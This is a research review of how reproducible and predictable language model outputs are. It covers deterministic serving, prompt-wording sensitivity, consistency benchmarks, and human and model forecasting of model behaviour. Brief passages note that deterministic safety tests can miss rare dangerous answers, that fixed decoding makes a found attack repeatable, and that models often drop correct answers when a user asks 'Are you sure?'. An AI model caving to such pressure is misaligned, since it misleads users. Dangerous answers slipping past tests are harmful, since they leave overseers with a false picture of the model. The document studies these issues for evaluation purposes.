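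Deterministic serving has since become faster. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast routines are batch-invariant on their own, and that results vary because the software switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, published in November 2026, fixes the few values that control this switching. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. The system must be tuned for the expected traffic to achieve the low figures. In the worst case, a set-up tuned for one kind of traffic took about four times as long on another.

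Deterministic modes also don't always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested two configurations each of vLLM and SGLang by checking whether the scores behind each token matched to the last bit. With Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every test. The fourth's scores matched in only 3 of 384 comparisons between generating a text token by token and processing the same text all at once. With Gemma 3 4B, all four configurations failed in every category of test.

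This is a stricter test than checking whether the text is the same, since most tiny score differences never change a token. Gemma 3 is also missing from the list of tested models in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, which describes the mode as still in beta. Qin and colleagues built their own system with machine-checked proofs of determinism. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models but is slower than the standard modes of both programs.

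Even a perfectly repeatable system guarantees the same output only on the same set-up. Outputs from Xin and colleagues' system match only within one deployment, which includes the type and number of GPUs and the software version. Du and colleagues got exact repeats within each number format, but switching between two 16-bit formats changed between 49% and 100% of the outputs, depending on the model and task.

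They also found that recomputing the final scores in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the top two were very close partly fixed the problem. This added less than 4% to the running time and, on one type of GPU, raised the share of identical outputs by 22 to 36 percentage points on models where it helped. The benefit disappeared when the server handled eight or more requests together, as busy servers usually do.

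### Repeatability is not foresight

Qin and colleagues define determinism for a fixed model and deployment. If two requests have the same prompt and their random number generators start in the same state, the scores and tokens must be identical at every position that both replies reach. Qin and colleagues point out that such a system can still produce wrong results. It can also produce results that nobody expected, because the definition only requires the two runs to match each other.

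Repeatability helps auditors check an output after the fact. Suppose a bank uses a model to assess loan applications and records the full context, the seed and the set-up. If a rejected applicant complains, an auditor can rerun the application and check that the output matches the record. The auditor can also change one detail, such as the applicant's age, and run it again. If the outcome changes, that detail must be the cause, whereas with an ordinary server the auditor would need many runs to rule out chance. The replay may fail if the bank has since changed its GPUs or number format, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

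None of this lets the bank predict what the model will write about tomorrow's applications. The bank could run the model on an application in advance, but that would simply be the first run. It would predict a later run only if the context were exactly the same, because even a trivial change of wording can alter the answer. Many contexts also can't be known in advance. If a model works through a company's inbox, for instance, its context will include emails that nobody has written yet. It is sensible for the bank to have someone check each assessment before acting on it, but this works just as well when the output is random.

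In the terms of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, making a model deterministic removes the forecaster's error due to chance, but not the error due to limited knowledge and computing power.

Unpredictability matters less for requests that recur word for word, such as a standard question on a company's website. Without random sampling, the first output predicts all later ones, at least until the company changes its model or software.

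### The case against forcing determinism

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that determinism is the wrong goal, because a language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and reducing it to one fixed reply per prompt hides what the model can do.

Their argument is most convincing for safety tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a request one time in 50. A tester who uses greedy decoding will probably see a safe reply, and on a deterministic server, repeating the test will always give that same reply. But if the model then serves customers with random sampling, a million such requests will produce about 20,000 dangerous answers. Joshi and colleagues report that single deterministic runs also underestimated how often models fail to follow instructions when the wording changes, and hid abilities that appeared only in some samples. They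 add that forced determinism hurts methods that take a majority vote over several sampled solutions, and that it makes an attack work every time once someone has found it.

These are good reasons not to judge a model by one greedy answer, and Yuan and colleagues also recommend several sampled runs with error bars where resources allow. But these reasons count much less against deterministic computation. Joshi and colleagues distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise, but most of the harms they describe come from removing the sampling. With deterministic computation, a tester can get both variety and repeatability by drawing 1,000 replies with 1,000 different seeds and replaying any of them later. Xin and colleagues did this with 512 solutions sampled at temperature 1 and reproduced all 512 exactly under a different server load.

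Numerical noise is also a poor source of variety. It left the first 102 tokens of the Feynman replies unchanged, and the amount of variation depends on server traffic. Joshi and colleagues themselves write that variation should reflect the model's uncertainty and not "uncontrolled numeric noise". The point about attacks is correct for systems that use greedy decoding or a fixed seed, but a repeatable attack is also easier for developers to study and fix.

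They distinguish three kinds of stability. Bitwise determinism means repeated runs give exactly the same output. Distributional reproducibility means different outputs keep appearing at the same rates, so a refusal rate measured this month will hold next month on other hardware. Semantic stability means the meaning or decision stays the same even if the words differ. A loan applicant mainly needs semantic stability, and bitwise determinism doesn't provide it, since a deterministic system can still approve an application and reject a paraphrase of it.

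### Random words, similar content

Sampled replies to an open-ended request are often similar in content, even though software draws each token partly at random. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 real requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and sampled 50 replies to each request from every model at temperature 1. They used another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computed how similar the lists were. On this scale, identical texts score 1, while replies to unrelated requests score 0.1 to 0.2.

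In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

More randomness reduced the similarity only a little. Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2, with a rule that excludes tokens much less likely than the top one. This produced fewer near-duplicates, but 61% of the pairs still scored above 0.8.

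Schaeffer and colleagues, who counted the river metaphors, object that replies to unrelated requests are too low a baseline for judging this similarity, because any two sensible answers to the same question will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They re-analysed replies from the original study and picked out pairs that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is smaller than it first appeared.

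Nobody in this debate has reliably measured how varied human answers to the same requests would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some through crowdsourcing, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may just reflect what humans write.

For someone trying to predict an output, it doesn't matter whether the cause is the models or their human sources. Guessing "a river" would also have been right for 90% of the metaphors for time in the original study's data, which came from 43 other models.

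Similarity scores are less informative about decisions. Two letters to a loan applicant would probably score as very similar even if one said "approved" and the other "declined", as long as the rest of the text matched. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the score is only a modest guide to whether two replies express the same idea. Finding out whether a model decides consistently requires comparing the decisions themselves over repeated runs.

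## How context changes the answer, and how often a model gets the same task right

Two customers of the same bank can type the same question into its chatbot and get different answers, even if the bank has removed all randomness from the software. The question is only part of the context, and every token in the context can affect the reply.

### What is in the context

Suppose a bank customer asks, "Can I still cancel?" The bank's software builds a much longer text, the context, around those four words. It might begin with today's date and the bank's instructions, such as a rule against giving legal advice. The earlier messages follow, showing that the customer means a loan they signed on Monday. The software may also search the bank's documents and add a page about cancellation rights. The model may then use a tool, such as a program that looks up the customer's account, and the result goes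 into the context too.

| Part of the context | Where it comes from | Can the customer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The bank | Usually not |
| Earlier messages | The customer and the model | Yes, but the software may shorten a long conversation before passing it on |
| Retrieved documents | A search program | Sometimes, as links |
| Tool results | Other software | Often not |
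| Order and formatting | The bank's software | No |

Any of these can change the answer. If the search finds last year's page, the model may state a deadline that no longer applies. If the account lookup fails, the model may ask a question instead of answering. Even the order of the documents can matter, because reordering the same facts changes the sequence of tokens the model receives.

The customer sees only the question and the reply, so the model may seem erratic when its answer changes because a document in its context changed. An engineer with the full record could find the cause. Context can have a large effect. For example, the claude.ai instructions prevented most of Claude Fable 5.1's harmful responses.

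### Warranted and unwarranted sensitivity

A good assistant changes its answer when a relevant fact changes. If customers have 14 days to cancel a loan, the answer to "Can I still cancel?" should be yes for a loan signed three days ago and no for one signed 20 days ago. This is warranted sensitivity, and a model without it would be consistent but would give one of these customers the wrong answer. Sensitivity is unwarranted when the answer changes only because of phrasing, for example because the customer wrote "Am I still able to cancel?" instead.

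In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) treat a rewording as preserving a question's meaning if a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer from the new version alone. Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" passes this test, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" fails because 8 days are 192 hours.

The test works well for questions with one right answer, but phrasing sometimes carries useful information. A message full of spelling mistakes may come from a child or someone still learning the language. That is a good reason to explain the cancellation rule in simpler words, though the deadline given should stay the same.

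### Formatting and the early results

The best-known early evidence that models are sensitive to details that shouldn't matter comes from changes to prompt format. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues tested open models on prompts that gave a few solved examples before the question. They changed only the format, such as capitalization, spacing and the marks between parts of the prompt. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats.

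That was the largest gap the study found. But models were still sensitive to format when they were larger, were given more examples or had been trained to follow instructions. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, so a format chosen for one couldn't be relied on for the rest.

Other researchers found similar effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between the solved examples could shift accuracy by 30 points. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which Llama-2-70B-chat scored only 9% with its worst prompt, 45 points lower than with its best. According to *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026), an earlier study of 11 classification tasks found that adding a space or a polite phrase changed some predictions.

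Some of this instability came from the scoring. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) point out that many testers score multiple-choice questions by taking the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, without reading its reply. Others search the reply for an exact string. Both methods can mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads the model to phrase it differently.

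Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, the accuracy of the open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points, when they scored it by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. When they instead had another language model read each reply and judge whether it matched the right answer, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

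Human judges largely agreed with the model that did the scoring. On a set of competition maths problems, even the automatic method gave steady results, because it recognised different ways of writing the same expression. So the largest gaps in the older literature probably came more from the scoring than from the models' abilities. Hua and colleagues tested newer models and did not repeat the experiment that found the 76-point gap, so their results don't show how much of it would remain with better scoring.

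### Newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, along with several open ones. They altered standard test questions in ways that should not affect the answer. In the samples they checked, 99.8% of the altered questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

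| Kind of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, split words, extra spaces and the like | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.6 | 5.1 | 11.5 |

Changes to quotation marks and line breaks hardly affected the commercial models but lowered the small Llama model's score by more than a fifth. Typos and similar errors lowered the scores of all three. Paraphrases had almost no negative effect on two of them, which fits the findings of Hua and colleagues. But Romanou and colleagues suggest this may be because the language model that wrote the paraphrases tidied up the questions and made them easier.

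These losses are much smaller than 76 points, and they are the worst in each group, so a typical change would lower accuracy less. The models had to answer with a single letter, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might reduce the losses a little. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before it answered, its accuracy rose, but the average loss from three damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

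Real messages often have several flaws at once. For the small open model Qwen3-8B, some pairs of changes to the prompt cut the score on the MMLU exam by up to about 45%, far more than either change did alone. The order of the two changes also affected the result.

### Two models with the same average

A drop in average accuracy shows only the net effect of a change, because new failures and new successes cancel out.

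Two models can get the same 90% score on an ordinary test but differ in how consistently they answer each question. Model A is always right on 90% of questions and always wrong on the other 10%, while Model B is right 90% of the time on every question.

Two other measures separate them. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. If a question has success rate p and the attempts are independent, then

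pass@k = average over questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over questions of p^k

For four attempts, the results are as follows.

| | Average score | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Model B | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |

A programmer who can check every attempt and keep one that works should choose B based on pass@4, while a company that wants to answer the same question correctly for four customers should choose A based on pass^4.

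Anyone who knows which questions Model A fails, from testing them or spotting a pattern, can also predict with certainty whether it will answer the next question correctly. With Model B, studying the question can't improve on a forecast that the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

Asking a question twice can reveal B's errors but not A's. If B answers a question twice, one answer will be right and the other wrong in 18% of cases, and a careful user will notice the disagreement. Both will be wrong in only 1%. A never gives a right and a wrong answer to the same question, so asking again gives no warning on the 10% of questions it fails.

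Real models fall between A and B. For a given average success rate, A has the highest possible pass^k, and B, which is equally good at every question, has the lowest. The more a model's success rate varies between questions, the closer it is to A.

### Where real models fall

Romanou and colleagues measured something close to a model's position between A and B. They recorded whether each model got each question right under each phrasing, counted as 1 or 0, and split the variance of these results into two parts:

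Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | question]) + E[Var(Y | question)]

The first part comes from differences between questions, and the second from differences between phrasings of the same question. Suppose model B's errors depend on phrasing instead of chance. A and B then have the same total variance, 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but A's is all between questions and B's is all between phrasings of the same question.

About half of the variance in most of the open models, and more than a quarter in the commercial models, was between phrasings of the same question. Romanou and colleagues ran each phrasing only once, so these shares may include some random variation and are upper limits on the effect of phrasing.

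A model with an average accuracy of 90% and a within-question share of one quarter would get a question right under both of two randomly chosen phrasings 87.75% of the time. The rate is 90% for A and 81% for B, so this model is closer to A.

A model's average score can stay steady across templates even when its correctness on individual questions changes. In tests by Hua and colleagues, people checked the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, correctness was the same every time, which the researchers take as evidence that templates have little effect. On the other 27%, answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. That share was 14% on ARC-Challenge, where Gemma-2's average score varied by only half a point.

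Thakur and colleagues reworded each problem about 20 times on average and tested eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. One model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of 500 school maths problems in their original wording. It solved 99.2% in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

The more wordings of a task a model is tested on, the less likely it is to solve all of them. A model that solved each wording 95% of the time, independently, would solve all of 20 wordings only 36% of the time. Phi-4's 38.2% is therefore compatible with a failure on roughly one rewording in 20.

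Some of the rewordings may also have been faulty. One original problem gives the thickness of four books and asks for the total. Phi-4 solved the original and three rewordings, but replied to a fourth that there was not enough information. The paper prints only part of that fourth rewording, which asks how much thinner the third book is than the second. The original problem stated this difference. If the full rewording left it out, Phi-4's reply was correct.

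Thakur and colleagues had a language model check that each rewording of a problem kept the same answer, but they did not compare the model's judgments with people's. When they used different models to write, check and score the rewordings, the share of problems that a model solved in the original wording but failed in at least one rewording fell from 46% to as little as 34%. The ranking of models from most to least fragile stayed nearly the same.

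They conclude that sensitivity to phrasing does not fade as models improve, because strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain. Much of that imbalance is arithmetic, since a model that already solves 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 percentage points but can lose up to 93. The better model was less sensitive when measured by the share of its correct answers that survived rewording. On the school maths problems, 59% of Phi-4's correct answers became wrong under at least one rewording, compared with 94% for Mistral-7B, which had solved only 48% of the problems to begin with.

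### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published a test that directly measures how consistent leading models are. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that most tests measure the hardest thing a model can do, and so miss failures on tasks that people find easy. Their test has 544 elementary prompts on 20 kinds of skill, such as counting objects, simple arithmetic and following instructions exactly. For one prompt, the model has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on the neon sign shown.

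The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout but keep the same logic. The correct answer may differ within a family, so the test measures whether the model answers each prompt correctly, not whether it gives the same answer each time.

A model gets credit for a family of four prompts only if it answers every prompt correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 correct answers (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Kelly and colleagues call this score family pass^4. The models answered each prompt six times, without standing instructions, web search or the ability to run code.

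Estimating pass^4 requires only four answers per prompt. With six, the usual method is to take all 15 ways of choosing four answers and calculate the share that contain no errors. If one of the six answers is wrong, only 5 of the 15 choices exclude it, so a single error lowers the prompt's score by two thirds.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try and solved every family at least once. Their family scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a family score of 80.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

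Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If each answer had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, as with model B, that figure would be only 70%. Astra gave about 72 wrong answers out of 3,264 (six to each of 544 prompts). If these had been scattered at random, about 41 of the 136 families would have had at least one wrong answer among the 16, but only the equivalent of ten did. Astra's errors are therefore concentrated in a few families, which makes it much closer to model A than to model B.

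A user who knew which families those were could avoid most of the errors. But they are hard to identify, because a family that a model sometimes fails may look just like one that it always solves. The type of input helps somewhat, since errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 31% came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% from miscounting objects.

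The test had more prompts with images (316) than with text alone (228), but even accounting for that, the error rate was at least about twice as high on prompts with images. Knowing that a task involves an image is useful, but it doesn't come close to identifying the prompts that will fail. More reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols, so users can't rely on it to fix these errors.

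### How far the exam's results generalise

The exam's main limitation is how Kelly and colleagues chose its questions. They kept a seed prompt only if at least one model in a calibration panel of five (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Gemini 3.1) got it wrong at least once in four tries. The prompt also had to be simple and relatable, and failing it had to be surprising. The exam therefore leaves out questions that all five models got right every time, which probably include most ordinary easy questions.

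Such a filter can strongly distort the mix. The panel gave 20 answers to each candidate question. If all five models get one question right 99.9% of the time and another 80% of the time, the chance of at least one error in 20 answers is 2% for the first question and 99% for the second. The second is therefore about 50 times as likely to be included.

The results therefore overstate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. A bank, for example, could not use them to conclude that its chatbot will get one simple question in 40 wrong. The bias may be weaker for the newest models, because the filter was based on older models' errors. The filter does not undermine the finding that models with nearly perfect scores on a single try can still fail to solve the same kind of problem consistently.

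People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three out of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. But one attempt by each of four people is little evidence of whether a single person would get all 16 answers in a family right, so the 90.8% figure isn't a benchmark for the family score.

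The exam also left out most of the context that matters in real use. Its prompts included no earlier messages, retrieved documents or tool results. Kelly and colleagues designed it this way so that the scores would reflect the model and not the software around it. A bank's chatbot can fail in more ways, for example if its search returns an outdated page.

### How much of the variation affects correctness

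Most changes in a model's output don't affect whether it is correct. In the maths tests described earlier, a change in server load often altered the wording but changed the result on at most 2.5% of problems.

Rewording the prompt has a somewhat larger effect. Hua and colleagues report agreement on a scale where 1 means all 12 templates give the same result on every question and 0 means they agree only as often as chance would produce. Gemma-2 scored 0.77 on ARC-Challenge. At 90% accuracy, two unrelated sets of results would differ on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of questions. An agreement of 0.77 reduces this to about 4%, so with two of the templates, Gemma-2 would get one right answer and one wrong answer on about one science question in 25.

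How often rewording changes whether a model is right depends heavily on how hard the questions are for it. On GPQA, a test of advanced science, Gemma-2 was always right or always wrong across all 12 templates for only 52% of questions, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. Partial guessing would produce this pattern, because small changes in wording can change a guess. But guessing can't be the whole explanation, since Thakur and colleagues found that rewording also turned correct answers into wrong ones when models had been confident about them.

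For questions with a clear right answer, a reasonable estimate is that one harmless change to the prompt switches a capable model's answer between right and wrong a few percent of the time. The wording of the answer changes far more often. The share of answers that switch may be several times higher for small models, garbled input, or questions at the edge of what a model can do.

A loan application often has no known correct answer, but the bank can still measure this kind of instability. It can rewrite each of a few hundred past applications in five ways, without changing any facts, and count how often the model's decision changes with the phrasing. This test would miss applicants whom the model wrongly rejects in all five versions, so the bank would also have to examine the decisions themselves.

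## How well people and models can tell in advance what a model will do

The surest way to learn what a model will write is to run it. But people often have to judge beforehand, such as when they decide whether to give a model a task. They may rely on their impressions of the model, forecasts from another model, or the model's self-reports.

### Why there is usually no shortcut

An ordinary model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore performs about 140 billion operations per token, or 14 trillion for a 100-token reply. A person doing one operation per second would need over 400,000 years to work out that reply by hand.

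Anyone can download an open model and inspect each operation. But as Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, people can't use the raw parameters to work out a model's answers, even though the parameters are a perfectly faithful account of it. They also can't skip to the end of a reply, because the 50th token, for example, depends on the 49 before it.

Nobody has ruled out a shorter calculation that gives the same reply as the model, and engineers already use a partial shortcut. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This saves time because many tokens are easy to guess. The large model still has to run because the small one gets some tokens wrong.

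Other shortcuts forecast something simpler than the model's exact words, such as whether the answer will be correct. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends this approach, arguing that anticipating every step is impractical and perhaps undesirable, since people want AI systems to produce things they couldn't produce themselves.

### What people expect of a model

People usually judge a model from a few of its answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles.

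For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one did not change people's estimate for the other. When estimates did change, the pattern was regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to learn. Wrong answers changed people's estimates more often than right ones, in 46% of cases compared with 32%, according to BERT's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to evaluate eight models. If people expected a model to succeed with probability b, a right answer scored b and a wrong answer scored α(1 − b). The researchers rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1. The weight α is larger for more cautious users. It is 1 for someone who relies on a model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 99 for someone who wants to be 99% sure.

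GPT-4 scored best with equal weights, at 0.569, but worst with a weight of 99 on mistakes, at 0.379. Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored best at that weight, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people trust the most capable models too much when mistakes have serious consequences.

However, the difference between 0.379 and 0.392 is small and comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 was worse than Alpaca. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. With a weight of 99, the score almost entirely measures how much people doubted the model on questions it got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 and Alpaca each around a 60% chance of success on the questions it failed.

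In one example, Llama-2-70B correctly tracked which soccer player was in which position after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could do the same in a very similar question, but it got that question wrong.

Such mistakes can make a more capable model worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who recognizes the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get no errors. If the same user assumes the second model can do all three and gives it equal numbers of each, a third of its answers will be wrong.

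Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked whether models make errors where people expect them to. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data, with 15 phrasings of each. People estimated how hard the questions were in one survey and judged whether the models' answers were correct in another.

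The models failed more often on questions that people considered harder, so human judgments of difficulty were a useful rough guide. But the models also failed on some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the lowest level of difficulty, after allowing for guessing. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, though on science questions it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

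Checking the answers didn't make up for this. Early models often gave responses that were plainly not answers, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers that people often accepted. Errors were both rare and easy to spot only for easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check.

The models in both studies are long out of date. In an addendum to their paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list similar failures by newer models, such as o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but this evidence is anecdotal and those models are now old too. Errors on easy questions have since become much rarer, but even the best models still made some in Humanity's First Exam.

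Some of the remaining errors may be easier to anticipate. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, reports nearly perfect scores on multiple-choice questions. The errors were concentrated in questions that required Bayesian probability or concerned changing scientific knowledge, and models from different companies gave the same wrong answers. A geneticist could learn to double-check answers to such questions. The study doesn't show that ordinary users' expectations are more accurate than they were in 2024.

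People may also predict a model better by thinking of a human than of a machine. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), participants' expectations of what would motivate a model correlated at 0.39 with the models' own reports. Expectations of what would motivate a human correlated slightly better, at 0.47. What models report about themselves may differ from what they do.

### Models that forecast other models

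An assessor is a program that predicts whether a model will succeed at a particular task. It learns from the model's past successes and failures, and can make its prediction before the model runs.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built assessors that use 18 scales of difficulty. Each scale measures how much a question demands of one ability or field of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or natural science, from 0 to 5 and above. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and rated how easy each answer was to guess. For each of 15 models, a simple machine-learning program then found which combinations of ratings were associated with the model's success.

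The same scales can describe a model. Its ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, have a demand of about 2, and the model gets 90.5% of them right. On a set of hard olympiad problems, where some demands reach 4 or 5, it gets 13.3% right.

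Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues scored the assessors with a measure called AUROC. It is the chance that an assessor gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A perfect assessor scores 1. Using the model's average accuracy as the forecast scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because every question gets the same forecast.

| Questions the assessor had to forecast | AUROC | Average gap between forecast and actual success rates |
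|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Questions from entirely new tests | 0.75 | 4 points |

Suppose a model gets 840 of 1,000 questions right, and a company has staff check the answers that an assessor rates least likely to be right. If the forecasts for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, an assessor with an AUROC of 0.84 could flag 114 of the 160 wrong answers while also flagging 168 right ones. An assessor with an AUROC of 0.75 would flag only 87 wrong answers if it flagged the same number of right ones. Either is much better than checking at random, but would miss many errors.

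Another assessor, a language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks. It fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new tests it did much worse than the assessor that used the scale ratings. This suggests that the scales capture something general about difficulty, while the language model relied more on features of particular tests. The language model also took 300 hours to train on a GPU, compared with four seconds on an ordinary processor for the other assessor.

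Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute most of the drop on new tests to gaps in their data. The training questions did not cover every combination of demands, and few were hard enough to challenge the strongest models. The drop was larger for reasoning models (0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (0.01 to 0.06). This matters because the leading models now reason before they answer, and the strongest model in the study was OpenAI's o1, from 2024. An assessor also has few failures to learn from when a model rarely fails.

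An assessor can't learn to forecast correctness on tasks without a known right answer, such as deciding most loan applications. But a bank could train one to forecast whether the model will approve an application, because that only requires a record of the model's past decisions. It might predict those decisions very well without giving any warning that they were bad.

### Models that forecast themselves

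The simplest way for a model to forecast its own performance is to state its confidence, such as an 80% chance of answering a question correctly. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, review several studies in which models learned to make such forecasts before answering, with some success on new kinds of question. But Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues note that training on human feedback can damage a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right. In the published version of the work on scales, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) add that a model's own uncertainty is no better a guide than an external assessor, and that measuring it often requires running the model.

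Binder and colleagues tested self-prediction more directly. They asked each model questions such as what the second character of its reply would be if it had to complete a certain sentence. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so they couldn't write the reply first and read off the character.

Before special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained models on each other's behaviour, using the same number and mix of examples.

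| Forecaster | Accuracy on Llama 3.1 70B's replies | Accuracy on GPT-4o's replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than other models did. More examples did not eliminate this advantage, and GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2%. In another experiment, further training changed GPT-4o's behaviour without training it to predict the new behaviour. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

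Binder and colleagues suggest that the network computes the reply internally and then works out the character from it. That would explain why the method failed with longer replies, which a model can't compute in a single step. Even after training, models that had to predict the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

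The advantage also disappeared for a behaviour that matters more in practice. Models often change a correct answer when a user asks, "Are you sure?" Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether hints or follow-up questions like this would change its answer, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%, and guessing would have given 50%. A model's view of itself may add nothing when an outsider can learn the pattern in its behaviour.

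*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict itself best because of differences between the models, without special access to its own workings. The table rules out the simplest version of this objection, that one model is the better forecaster. But a model is also more similar to itself than to any other model, so if it only judges which reply would be most natural, its judgment will tend to match its own reply.

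Much of the research since then concerns whether models can detect changes that researchers make to their internal activity. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several papers on this. A model might detect such a change and still be unable to forecast its next reply. Binder and colleagues say their forecasts have no practical use yet, because anyone who wants to know what a model would do in such a simple case can run it.

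### Predicting from explanations

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" to "Can penguins fly?" If it does, the explanation has helped the reader predict the model, even though penguins can't fly.

Chen and colleagues tested whether people could use explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict the models' other answers. People read a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then inferred how the model would answer related yes-or-no questions. Among the questions for which they thought the explanation implied an answer, a little over half of those tried, their inferences were right 77% to 84% of the time.

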